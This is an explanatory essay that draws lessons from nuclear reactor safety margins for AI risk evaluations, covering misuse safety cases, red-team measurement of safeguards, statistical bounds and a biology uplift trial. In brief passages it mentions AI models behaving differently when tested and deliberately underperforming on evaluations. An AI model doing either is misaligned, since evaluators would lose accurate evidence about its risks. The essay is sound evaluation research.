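Engineers call the new method best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis. The model should predict the average of the experimental results, whereas an Appendix K model is meant to overpredict temperatures. Analysts then estimate how far off the prediction could be and add that margin before comparing the result with the limit. For example, if a model predicts a peak of 1,800 °F and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150 °F, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true peak is below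 about 2,047 °F. The NRC's guide recommends adding two standard deviations, because the errors may not follow the assumed distribution exactly. That gives 2,100 °F, which is still below the limit.

The NRC chose 95 per cent mainly because engineers already used it for similar questions, not because it had calculated how much risk was acceptable. The method therefore still depends on a judgment about how cautious to be, but anyone can see what that judgment is.

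Most of the work goes into estimating the model's errors. Analysts compare its predictions with experiments at several scales, because a model that works for a small rig may fail for a power station. They also check quantities other than the peak temperature, in case two errors cancel out in that prediction. Most rigs that imitate a whole accident use electrically heated rods, so they provide no evidence about decay heat or the behaviour of real fuel. Analysts have to account for those uncertainties separately.

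Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, criticise how engineers estimate uncertainty in practice. The standard method, introduced in 1989 to meet the new rule, relies on experts to decide which physical processes matter and which experiments are relevant to a full-size reactor. Lin and Dinh find that these decisions remain largely implicit, so biases can go unnoticed, and that evidence from small rigs can distort the uncertainty estimate. Engineers still need expert judgment, although measurement has made their assumptions smaller and easier to test.

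### Why 59 runs are enough

A reactor model has many uncertain inputs, such as how well the fuel conducts heat. Analysts can draw a value for each input at random from its plausible range, run the model, record the peak temperature, and repeat with new values. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, set out how many runs this takes.

Suppose the temperature would exceed the limit in more than 5 per cent of cases. Each run would then have less than a 95 per cent chance of staying below the limit, and the chance that 59 independent runs all did so would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. If all 59 do stay below it, analysts can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of cases would, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95. In general, if N runs all stay below the limit, the confidence that at least a share γ of cases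 would do so is

1 − γᴺ.

With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9 per cent, just short of the target. The calculation works for any number of uncertain inputs and any distribution of results, so it is useful for models too complicated to analyse directly. The same calculation puts an upper limit on an AI model's success rate when it has failed every attempt.

Raising both figures from 95 to 99 per cent requires 459 runs. Analysts who use the second-highest result as their bound, so that one extreme run does not decide the outcome, need 93 runs for the original standard. Bayesian statistics save only one run if the analysts start with no evidence about the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference can save more because it also uses earlier evidence.

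Pál and Makai tested the formula on an invented quantity that exceeds 27.7 in exactly 5 per cent of cases. They generated 1,000 series of 58 values each, and in 949 of them the highest value was above 27.7, close to the 950 they expected. In the other 51 series, using the highest value as a bound would have set the bound too low. The highest values ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, so two teams doing the same analysis correctly could report very different bounds.

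### Objections to both methods

Pál and Makai doubt that analysts can always tell which assumptions are conservative. In a system where small changes can have disproportionate effects, two assumptions that each overstate the danger on their own may understate it when combined. For example, suppose one assumption exaggerates the heat in the core and another exaggerates the build-up of pressure. Each alone raises the calculated fuel temperature. But together they might raise the calculated pressure enough to start a backup pump that neither would have started alone, making the calculated fuel temperature lower than in a realistic calculation.

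Appendix K partly accounts for this problem. Analysts have to test many break sizes and several leakage rates, and widen the usual range if the hottest result lies outside it. But they don't have to test every combination of the other assumptions.

The 59-run method has weaknesses too. Pál and Makai stress that a system can pass at the 95 per cent level and still exceed the limit in rare cases, and they recommend stricter standards despite the cost.

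They also warn against testing several results separately. A reactor has to meet limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. If analysts show only that it meets each limit in 95 per cent of cases, the failures might all occur in different cases, and the reactor could break at least one limit in up to 15 per cent of cases. Analysts can avoid this by counting a run as a success only when it meets all three limits. If all of 59 runs succeed, analysts can be 95 per cent confident that the reactor would meet all three limits in at least 95 per cent of cases.

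Random runs also can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. If the model leaves out an important physical process, or if the analysts choose the wrong range for an input, all 59 runs may stay below the limit when the real reactor would exceed it. Only the experiments can show whether the model describes the reactor accurately.

### A better flow meter

Companies that continued to use Appendix K had to assume 102 per cent power, however accurate their instruments were. Operators work out a reactor's power partly from the flow of feedwater, the water the plant heats to make steam. Most plants inferred this flow from the drop in pressure across a narrowed section of pipe. The manufacturer Caldon offered a more accurate meter, which timed pulses of sound travelling through the water. In 1999 the NRC exempted the Comanche Peak plant from the 102 per cent requirement because of this meter. The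 NRC expected other plants to ask for the same exemption and decided to change the rule.

Before changing the rule, the NRC had to find out what the 2 per cent margin was for. *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), its notice announcing the change, describes its search through the records of the original hearing. The 1974 rule said the margin allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that it might cover other errors too. A 1973 draft had mentioned only instrumentation error. The NRC could not establish when or why the wording had changed, and it found no reason for choosing 2 per cent. It asked the public whether the margin should cover anything else, received no suggestions, and concluded that the margin was only for errors in measuring power.

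All six organisations that commented supported the change, but all of them (four electricity companies, the industry's association and Caldon) stood to gain from it. The NRC's technical evidence was stronger support. The NRC expected a 1 per cent change in power to alter the peak cladding temperature by only about 15 °F. Even if it had misunderstood the purpose of the 2 per cent margin, the whole margin changed that temperature by only about 30 °F, while the other assumptions in Appendix K added hundreds of degrees.

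Under the amended rule, which took effect on 31 July 2000, a company can assume less than 102 per cent if it shows that the lower figure covers the error in its power measurement. A plant that can measure its power to within 0.6 per cent can apply to run 1.4 per cent above its old licensed level, and the accident analysis will still assume the same power as before (1.014 × 1.006 is about 1.02). The industry association argued that a lower chance of exceeding the analysed power meant better safety. The NRC disagreed, because other margins may shrink slightly when a plant runs at higher power.

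The NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants* calls these increases "measurement uncertainty recapture". The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 73 of them from 1999 to 2021, each between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. They add up to about 3,456 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,150 megawatts of electricity, slightly more than one large reactor produces.

The NRC also considered what should happen if the measurement failed or was wrong. If the new meter stops working, the plant has to use another instrument and allow for its larger error, which may mean running at lower power. If a company discovers that its measurement error is greater than 2 per cent, it has to correct the problem or reduce power. The industry association wanted companies to be able to offset such an error against the excess caution elsewhere in Appendix K, but the NRC refused to let them apply the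 appendix "piecemeal". A company that wants credit for realistic assumptions has to use the realistic method for the whole analysis and account for all the uncertainties, including those that count against it.

In January 2004 the NRC allowed the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to raise its power from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat. The nuclear supplier Westinghouse then told the operator that the plant's ultrasonic meter might not be accurate enough. The operator, which had not yet raised the power, asked the NRC on 7 May to restore the old limit, and the NRC did so a week later.

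Some of the old assumptions are still in force. In August 2026, companies using Appendix K still had to multiply the 1971 decay-heat values by 1.2, although a newer standard had been available since 1994. Research also led the NRC to propose new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), but the 2,200 °F limit was still in the regulations in July 2026.

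### What carries over to AI models

The same well-understood laws of mass, energy and momentum apply in a test rig and a power station, so nuclear engineers can use them to judge whether a result from the rig is likely to hold in the station. AI evaluators have no comparable laws connecting a model's score on biology questions with a novice's success in a laboratory. They have to find the connection by experiment, and it may change when a new model has different strengths.

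AI evaluators can repeat experiments more easily, since they can run many tests thousands of times at little cost. But the 59-run calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that will occur in practice, and attackers look for the cases that work. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 5 per cent of random attempts, which is about the most that 59 failures in a row would allow. An attacker who makes 59 random attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each failure will do better. Unlike cladding, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Random sampling is better suited to measuring how often a filter blocks legitimate researchers, because a developer can draw the test cases from researchers' real requests.

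Reactor designs also change slowly. The research behind the 1988 amendment took more than a decade, and its results still applied to plants already running in 1974. By the time Anthropic's laboratory trial ended, the company had moved on to more capable models. Nuclear companies have to update their analyses too, but the changes are usually small enough to track. They have 30 days to report any change or error that alters the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F. Smaller changes count towards the same threshold regardless of direction, so an increase of 30 °F and a decrease of 30 °F count as 60 °F. An AI developer could apply a similar rule to tests that it can repeat quickly, and rerun them whenever it gives a model new tools or training. It couldn't do this with a laboratory trial that takes months.

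The NRC had the expertise and authority to check what companies told it. It developed its own accident models, reviewed requests to raise power, and could restrict a plant's operation if the analysis was inadequate. AI companies still largely choose their own thresholds, tests and safety margins. Of the conditions that helped nuclear regulators relax their assumptions, the ability to check companies' claims is the one governments could do most to create for AI without waiting for a scientific advance.

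## A misuse safety case that puts numbers on its assumptions

A nuclear company that buys a better flow meter knows what it stands to gain, because regulations set out how the measurement enters the accident analysis. AI developers rarely have such a link between a test and a decision. A developer might find that skilled testers needed 40 hours to get past its safeguards and still not know whether to release the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, wanted to provide that link. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that developers need a measure of how well their safeguards work and need to know what value of it corresponds to a given level of risk.

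Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show one way to supply both. They imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Capability tests have confirmed the danger, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous and has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low.

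### The claims

The developer's main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold T. The threshold is a number, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage per year. The developer supports the main claim with three others:

- The model can push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk from that pathway stays below T.
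- The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the model is available.

For the first, the developer relies on experts to interpret the capability tests. Most of the work goes into the second, where the developer has to show that its estimate bounds the risk a month ahead, that this bound is below T, and that it can correct a growing risk within a month of noticing it.

The month is arbitrary, so Clymer and colleagues test it by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk takes about three months to pass T because novices need a long time to complete an attempt, so a developer that reacts within one month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this would not work for harms that someone could cause in a few days.

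### From hours of effort to yearly harm

The developer measures effort by recording how long a red team spends trying to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests chosen by experts. It grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. The results give a curve of how much time the safeguards would add for an attacker making any given number of requests.

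An "uplift model" converts this curve into harm per year. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), how long novices are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed in a given time without AI. With the help of capability tests, they also estimate the chance of success with an unguarded model and the number of requests a novice would make per day. The yearly risk is then

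R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how novices' time is distributed. The integral is just the average chance of success. The output is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model at all. (The paper's formula for the risk with no model contains the success curve for the unguarded model, which seems to be a slip.)

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing people down. A novice who needs r requests to reach a certain chance of success still reaches it with safeguards, but only after the extra time that the red team's curve gives for r requests.

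Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice makes two requests a day and that safeguards add a day to each request. Sixty requests take 30 days without safeguards and 90 days with them. Suppose also that 80 per cent of novices give up after 30 days and the rest after 90.

| Chance of success (per cent) | After 30 days | After 90 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |
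| Model without safeguards | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.3 | 2 | 0.64 |

With safeguards, 90 days of work achieve what 30 did before, and 30 days achieve what 10 did (here, a 0.3 per cent chance of success). If there are ten attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage, the model adds $252 million a year in expected harm without safeguards and $36 million with them. If the threshold T were $50 million, the developer could release the model only with the safeguards.

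The formula, taken literally, can underestimate the chance of success when safeguards are very strong. If safeguards added ten days to each request, a novice would complete fewer than nine requests in 90 days, and the formula would put his chance of success below that of someone without AI. In practice he would stop using the model. A developer should therefore never let the estimated chance fall below the figure for no AI, or the model will appear to prevent attacks.

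### Where the safety case is cautious

Clymer and colleagues build caution into the measurement by making the red team's task easier than a novice's. The testers are more skilled, earn bonuses for success and have no financial stake in the model's release. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice would need answers in a particular order. They can submit wrong answers without penalty, while a novice who acted on one would lose time. The developer also assumes that novices can always use as many requests per day as they could at the busiest stage of an attempt.

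A developer can relax several of these choices by doing more work. For example, it could establish the order in which a novice would need the answers and make the testers follow it. The testers would probably take longer, and the estimated risk would fall. Clymer and colleagues warn that simply assigning requests in a random order might be too permissive.

The uplift model also rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. How to do this is not always obvious. For example, the uplift model keeps the number of attempts fixed, although an impressive AI model might tempt people to try who otherwise would not have. Experts could raise the number to allow for this, but they would have to guess by how much. Expert assessment is the only evidence in the safety case that the assumptions and estimates are conservative.

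Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it better than no model. They note that developers can handle the uncertainty by choosing conservative values, but warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. They leave to future work how to make evaluations reliable without making them highly conservative.

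### When a passed test justifies dropping a safeguard

Whether an evaluation is too conservative depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a dangerous model without a certain safeguard would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that the safeguard would prevent all of it but cause 10 units through delays and false alarms. The safeguard is worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Evaluators put the chance at 5 per cent, so without further evidence they should keep the safeguard.

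They then run a test that a harmless model passes 80 per cent of the time. A dangerous model passes with probability m, the miss rate. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is

0.05m / (0.05m + 0.95 × 0.8).

If the miss rate is 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.65 per cent. The expected harm is then 6.5, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer can drop the safeguard. If the miss rate is 30 per cent, the chance falls only to about 1.9 per cent, the expected harm is 19, and the safeguard should stay. The decision changes at a miss rate of about 15 per cent.

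With the same numbers, a developer that always uses the safeguard loses 10 per model. One that drops the safeguard when a model passes the test with the 10 per cent miss rate loses 7.35 on average, including the expected harm from dangerous models that pass. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than the difference, 2.65. With a miss rate of 30 per cent, the developer would keep the safeguard whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision, even though a pass cuts the estimated chance of danger by more than half.

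The acceptable miss rate also depends on the starting estimate. If evaluators started at 10 per cent, they would need a miss rate below about 7 per cent to drop the safeguard. If they started at 2 per cent, they could accept a miss rate of almost 40 per cent. People who disagree about how dangerous models are in general will therefore disagree about how good a test has to be.

Evaluators can estimate how often harmless models pass by testing older and weaker ones. They have far fewer models that they know to be dangerous, so they rarely know how often a dangerous model would pass. They may also underestimate that rate if some models deliberately do badly on the tests.

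Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how the quality of tests affects the chance of missing a dangerous capability. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests never give false alarms, so the highest level detected is a lower bound on the true level. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is at 5 and there is little testing above 6. Even when models reach the top of the scale, evaluators have about a 10 per cent chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold if the tests below 6 are good, and a 40 per cent chance if those tests are weak. Continuing the same weak tests up to 10 lowers the chance to just under 10 per cent, because evaluators get another opportunity to notice with each later test.

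With a 40 per cent miss rate, the calculation above would give a 2.6 per cent chance of danger after a pass, well above the 1 per cent limit. Bova and colleagues chose their figures only for illustration, and they say that putting accurate numbers on real tests "will usually be challenging".

### What a run of failures can show

Evaluators who don't know a test's miss rate can still use a run of failures to bound how often a model succeeds at the tested task. If all of n representative attempts fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3. This approximates the calculation behind the 59 reactor runs, and is good once n is above about 30.

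Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial shows no sign of a suspected side effect. If none of 1,500 patients has it, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. The bound can also be too cautious. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that regulators want companies to use the rule to classify some side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, which can make a very rare effect look more common than it is.

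The rule also shows how hard it would be to establish a miss rate. In the example above, the developer needed a miss rate below about 15 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, evaluators would have to run the test on 18 independent models known to be dangerous and catch every one.

Evaluators have to be careful about what they count as an attempt, because counts of runs and counts of tasks are not interchangeable. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines cases in which AI developers reported no successes, or almost none. An OpenAI result covered repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each, depending on complexity. If a model fails ten tasks 30 times each, a developer might claim 300 failures and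 an upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate. But the sample is only ten when estimating the share of tasks that the model can solve within 30 attempts, and the upper bound on that share is about 26 per cent.

Some risks are too rare for this method. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests has a 97 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without one, but would give about 100 harmful answers over ten million requests. Evaluators can sometimes get round this by counting borderline answers as harmful, which makes the event common enough to measure.

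### Thresholds derived from expected harm

The example safety case takes its threshold T as given. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put companies' differently worded thresholds on a common scale by calculating expected harm. For each kind of attack they use

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They compare the harm with and without an AI model, and scale the difference according to how freely people can use the model.

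For cybercrime, the safety case starts from a published estimate of $500 billion of damage a year without AI and divides this among ten kinds of attack. It assumes 80 million phishing attempts a year, with $10,000 of harm from each success. It also assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would increase attempts by 20 per cent, and that 12 per cent of the added attempts would succeed. The added phishing would then cause 0.2 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion of harm a year. The added harm from all ten kinds of attack comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service.

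Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates of yearly harm with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risks. The law applies the figure to single incidents, so they treat it only as a rough yardstick for a yearly total. They estimate that public access would cause 68 times that amount of harm, access restricted to vetted users $0.32 billion, and use only inside the company less than $0.01 billion.

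They are open about how little evidence supports most of the inputs, and describe only the worldwide damage as anchored to an outside estimate.

| Input | Basis | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide damage | Published estimate from victim surveys and security spending; 90 per cent range $100 billion to $1 trillion | Scales every dollar figure |
| Success at a simulated attack on a company network | Test result: 6 successes in 10 attempts | Accounts for $18 billion of the $67.9 billion |
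| Division among ten kinds of attack | Guesses, adjusted to add up to $500 billion | Determines which attackers matter most |
| Extra attempts due to AI | Guesses | Scales the harm from AI |
| Protection from restricted access | Guesses without cited sources | Decides whether restricted access is acceptable |

They also have two conflicting estimates of the simulated attack's success rate. The test gives 60 per cent, while multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4 per cent. They use the test result and do not resolve the conflict. With the lower figure, the total would be about $52 billion.

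The threshold they propose for hacking doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They want developers to apply stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from triggering the threshold. But with the statistical method they specify, a single success is enough to put the bound above zero.

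For biology, they conclude that nobody can yet calculate a threshold this way. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there are no records for checking estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. A laboratory trial can measure part of the chance of success, but experts would have to estimate the rest. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also sets out to convert test results into risk estimates, using historical cases, experts' judgments and rates from comparable events.

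### Where the caution goes

Writing down numbers doesn't make an evaluation less conservative if experts pad the ones they can't measure. In the invented example of the novices, the safeguards cut the expected harm from $252 million to $36 million a year. If the experts had tripled both the number of attempts and the damage per success as a precaution, the estimate with safeguards would have been $324 million, more than the best estimate without them. The example safety case could have this problem because it relies on conservative expert estimates of the inputs. Experts could avoid it as nuclear engineers did, by using realistic inputs and adding a single margin at the end. Anterola and colleagues recommend calculating with ranges but have not yet done so.

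Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime model also has errors in both directions. It overstates harm by ignoring how AI helps defenders, and probably understates it by tying the number of attacks to the number of human attackers, since autonomous models could launch many more. They call the second assumption "conservative", but safety engineers use that word for assumptions that overstate harm. Nobody has measured either error, so the estimate of total harm might be too high or too low.

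Even so, explicit numbers let a developer check whether a better measurement could change its decision. In the cybercrime model, an AI that failed every attempt at the simulated attack would still cause an estimated $49.9 billion of harm a year under public access. That is about 50 times the $1 billion threshold, so public access would fail the test whatever the simulation showed. Most of the estimate comes from guesses about how many extra low-skill attacks AI would make possible.

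Restricted access passes by a much smaller margin, a factor of about three, and would fail if vetting worked a third as well as Anterola and colleagues guess. A company could partly measure how well vetting works, for instance by hiring people to apply under false identities and counting how many get in.

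## Help for novices in biology: from question tests to a laboratory trial

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below the policy's threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4.

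The decision rested on more than the tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing the weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put the new protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections working before a model required them, and it expected to improve them through use. Besides the classifiers, the protections included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's files. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

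The decision was also provisional. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It did not say in its announcement which result would justify that conclusion.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help, without definitive evidence that the system could do so. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Google also strengthened its precautions that year, and all three companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

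### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 showed

In the test closest to its threshold, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25 per cent to the internet-only group, 42 per cent to the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released at the same time), and 63 per cent to the group with Opus 4.

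Anthropic measured uplift by dividing a group's score by the internet group's score. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic's earlier analysis had indicated that the risk would remain acceptable at ratios up to 2.8 and increase significantly at 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical mistake, but Anthropic still thought the result was too close to that threshold to rule out the danger.

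A rough calculation supports that judgment. Anthropic reports the averages as 25 ± 13, 42 ± 11 and 63 ± 13. If the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine members, the 95 per cent range for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes values well above 2.8. For Sonnet 4 the range ends at about 2.5. This might explain why Anthropic ruled out the danger for one model and not the other, a difference that puzzled some critics. But Anthropic doesn't make this argument, and it tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. If the margins are standard errors instead, the ranges are so wide that the trial could not have ruled out the danger for either model.

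The trial also could not have shown that a model was above the higher line; it could only clear a model or leave the question open. Because the internet group scored 25 per cent, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it could not have been met either, because the difference could be at most 0.75.

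Anthropic's other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1 per cent | Above | Above |
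| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' checks | A complete, workable design | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 crossed the upper line on one of the long tasks. Sonnet 4 fell between the lines on both, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. The questions with images were no longer useful, since even the older Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts. On the weapons questions, both new models scored slightly below their predecessors, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

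All of these tests measured knowledge or planning. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theory, or how uplift on a test translated into uplift in the real world. After the release, Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked whether such evaluations actually measure the risk of amateurs developing bioweapons. Anthropic had already funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

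### A trial in a real laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could beat 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran the later trial. The few laboratory studies had been very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with 8 and 10 participants.

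Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger experiment by the non-profit Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from the biological sciences and about a third from other scientific and technical fields, so the participants were a fair match for the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers, helped fund the experiment and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

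The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4, so the trial was directly relevant to the decision Anthropic had made in May. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help before the main safeguard took effect. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment.

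Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together they modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three middle tasks, which they called the core sequence, as their main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

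Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. When Hong and colleagues counted only the people who attended nearly every session, the gap widened, to 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent, and became statistically significant. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

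So few people completed the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 per cent. For the core sequence alone, the estimated multiplier was 1.32.

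The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who never starts a task misses every step in it, so an early lead can persist through the rest of the task. It does suggest that the models helped people get started.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

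A trial that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small to detect one. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent (counting differences in either direction), and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, a trial would need 7.85 × 0.162 / 0.0036, or about 350 people per group. The same approximation gives the chance that a trial with 77 people per group would detect increases of various sizes:

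| Rise in success rate | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 77 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 per cent | About 1,200 | 11 per cent |
| 6 to 12 per cent | About 350 | 26 per cent |
| 6 to 18 per cent | About 110 | 64 per cent |
| 6 to 30 per cent | About 36 | 98 per cent |

Even if AI had doubled novices' chances of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had a 74 per cent chance of missing the effect. The developer in the earlier safeguard example could accept a miss rate of about 15 per cent. Hong and colleagues used a test for improvement only, which is somewhat more sensitive, but still estimate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

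The trial was weaker than planned because far fewer people completed the core sequence than the researchers had expected. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted lower rates, 12 and 27 per cent, but those were also far too high.

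In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard for such studies. Overlooking a real danger is worse in a safety study than raising a false alarm, although researchers usually worry more about false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. Detecting a doubling from 6 to 12 per cent with that reliability would take about 585 people per group. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test. This requires them to name the largest acceptable effect in advance and claim safety only if the plausible range of effects lies within that limit.

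By this standard, the laboratory trial is informative about large effects. In the raw results for the core sequence, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent range from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence that the uplift from these models, for novices like these, was below fivefold, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of the largest acceptable uplift. The trial leaves open whether the uplift was below twofold.

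The upper end of that range is also slightly below 2.8, the ratio that Anthropic had called acceptable. Taken literally, this would have supported removing the stronger protections from Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic's ratio was for uplift across the whole process of acquiring a weapon, compared with what people could do with the tools of 2023. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A determined attacker might also learn to use the models better than students did after four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

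Future trials could get more information from the same number of people by measuring steps that more of them complete. Researchers would need about 200 people per group to detect a 1.25-fold improvement in the success rate for growing cells, a step at which more than half of the internet group succeeded. They would need about 4,400 per group to detect the same relative improvement from a starting rate of 6 per cent. But success at one easier step is weaker evidence that someone could finish the whole process.

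### The study of computer-based tasks

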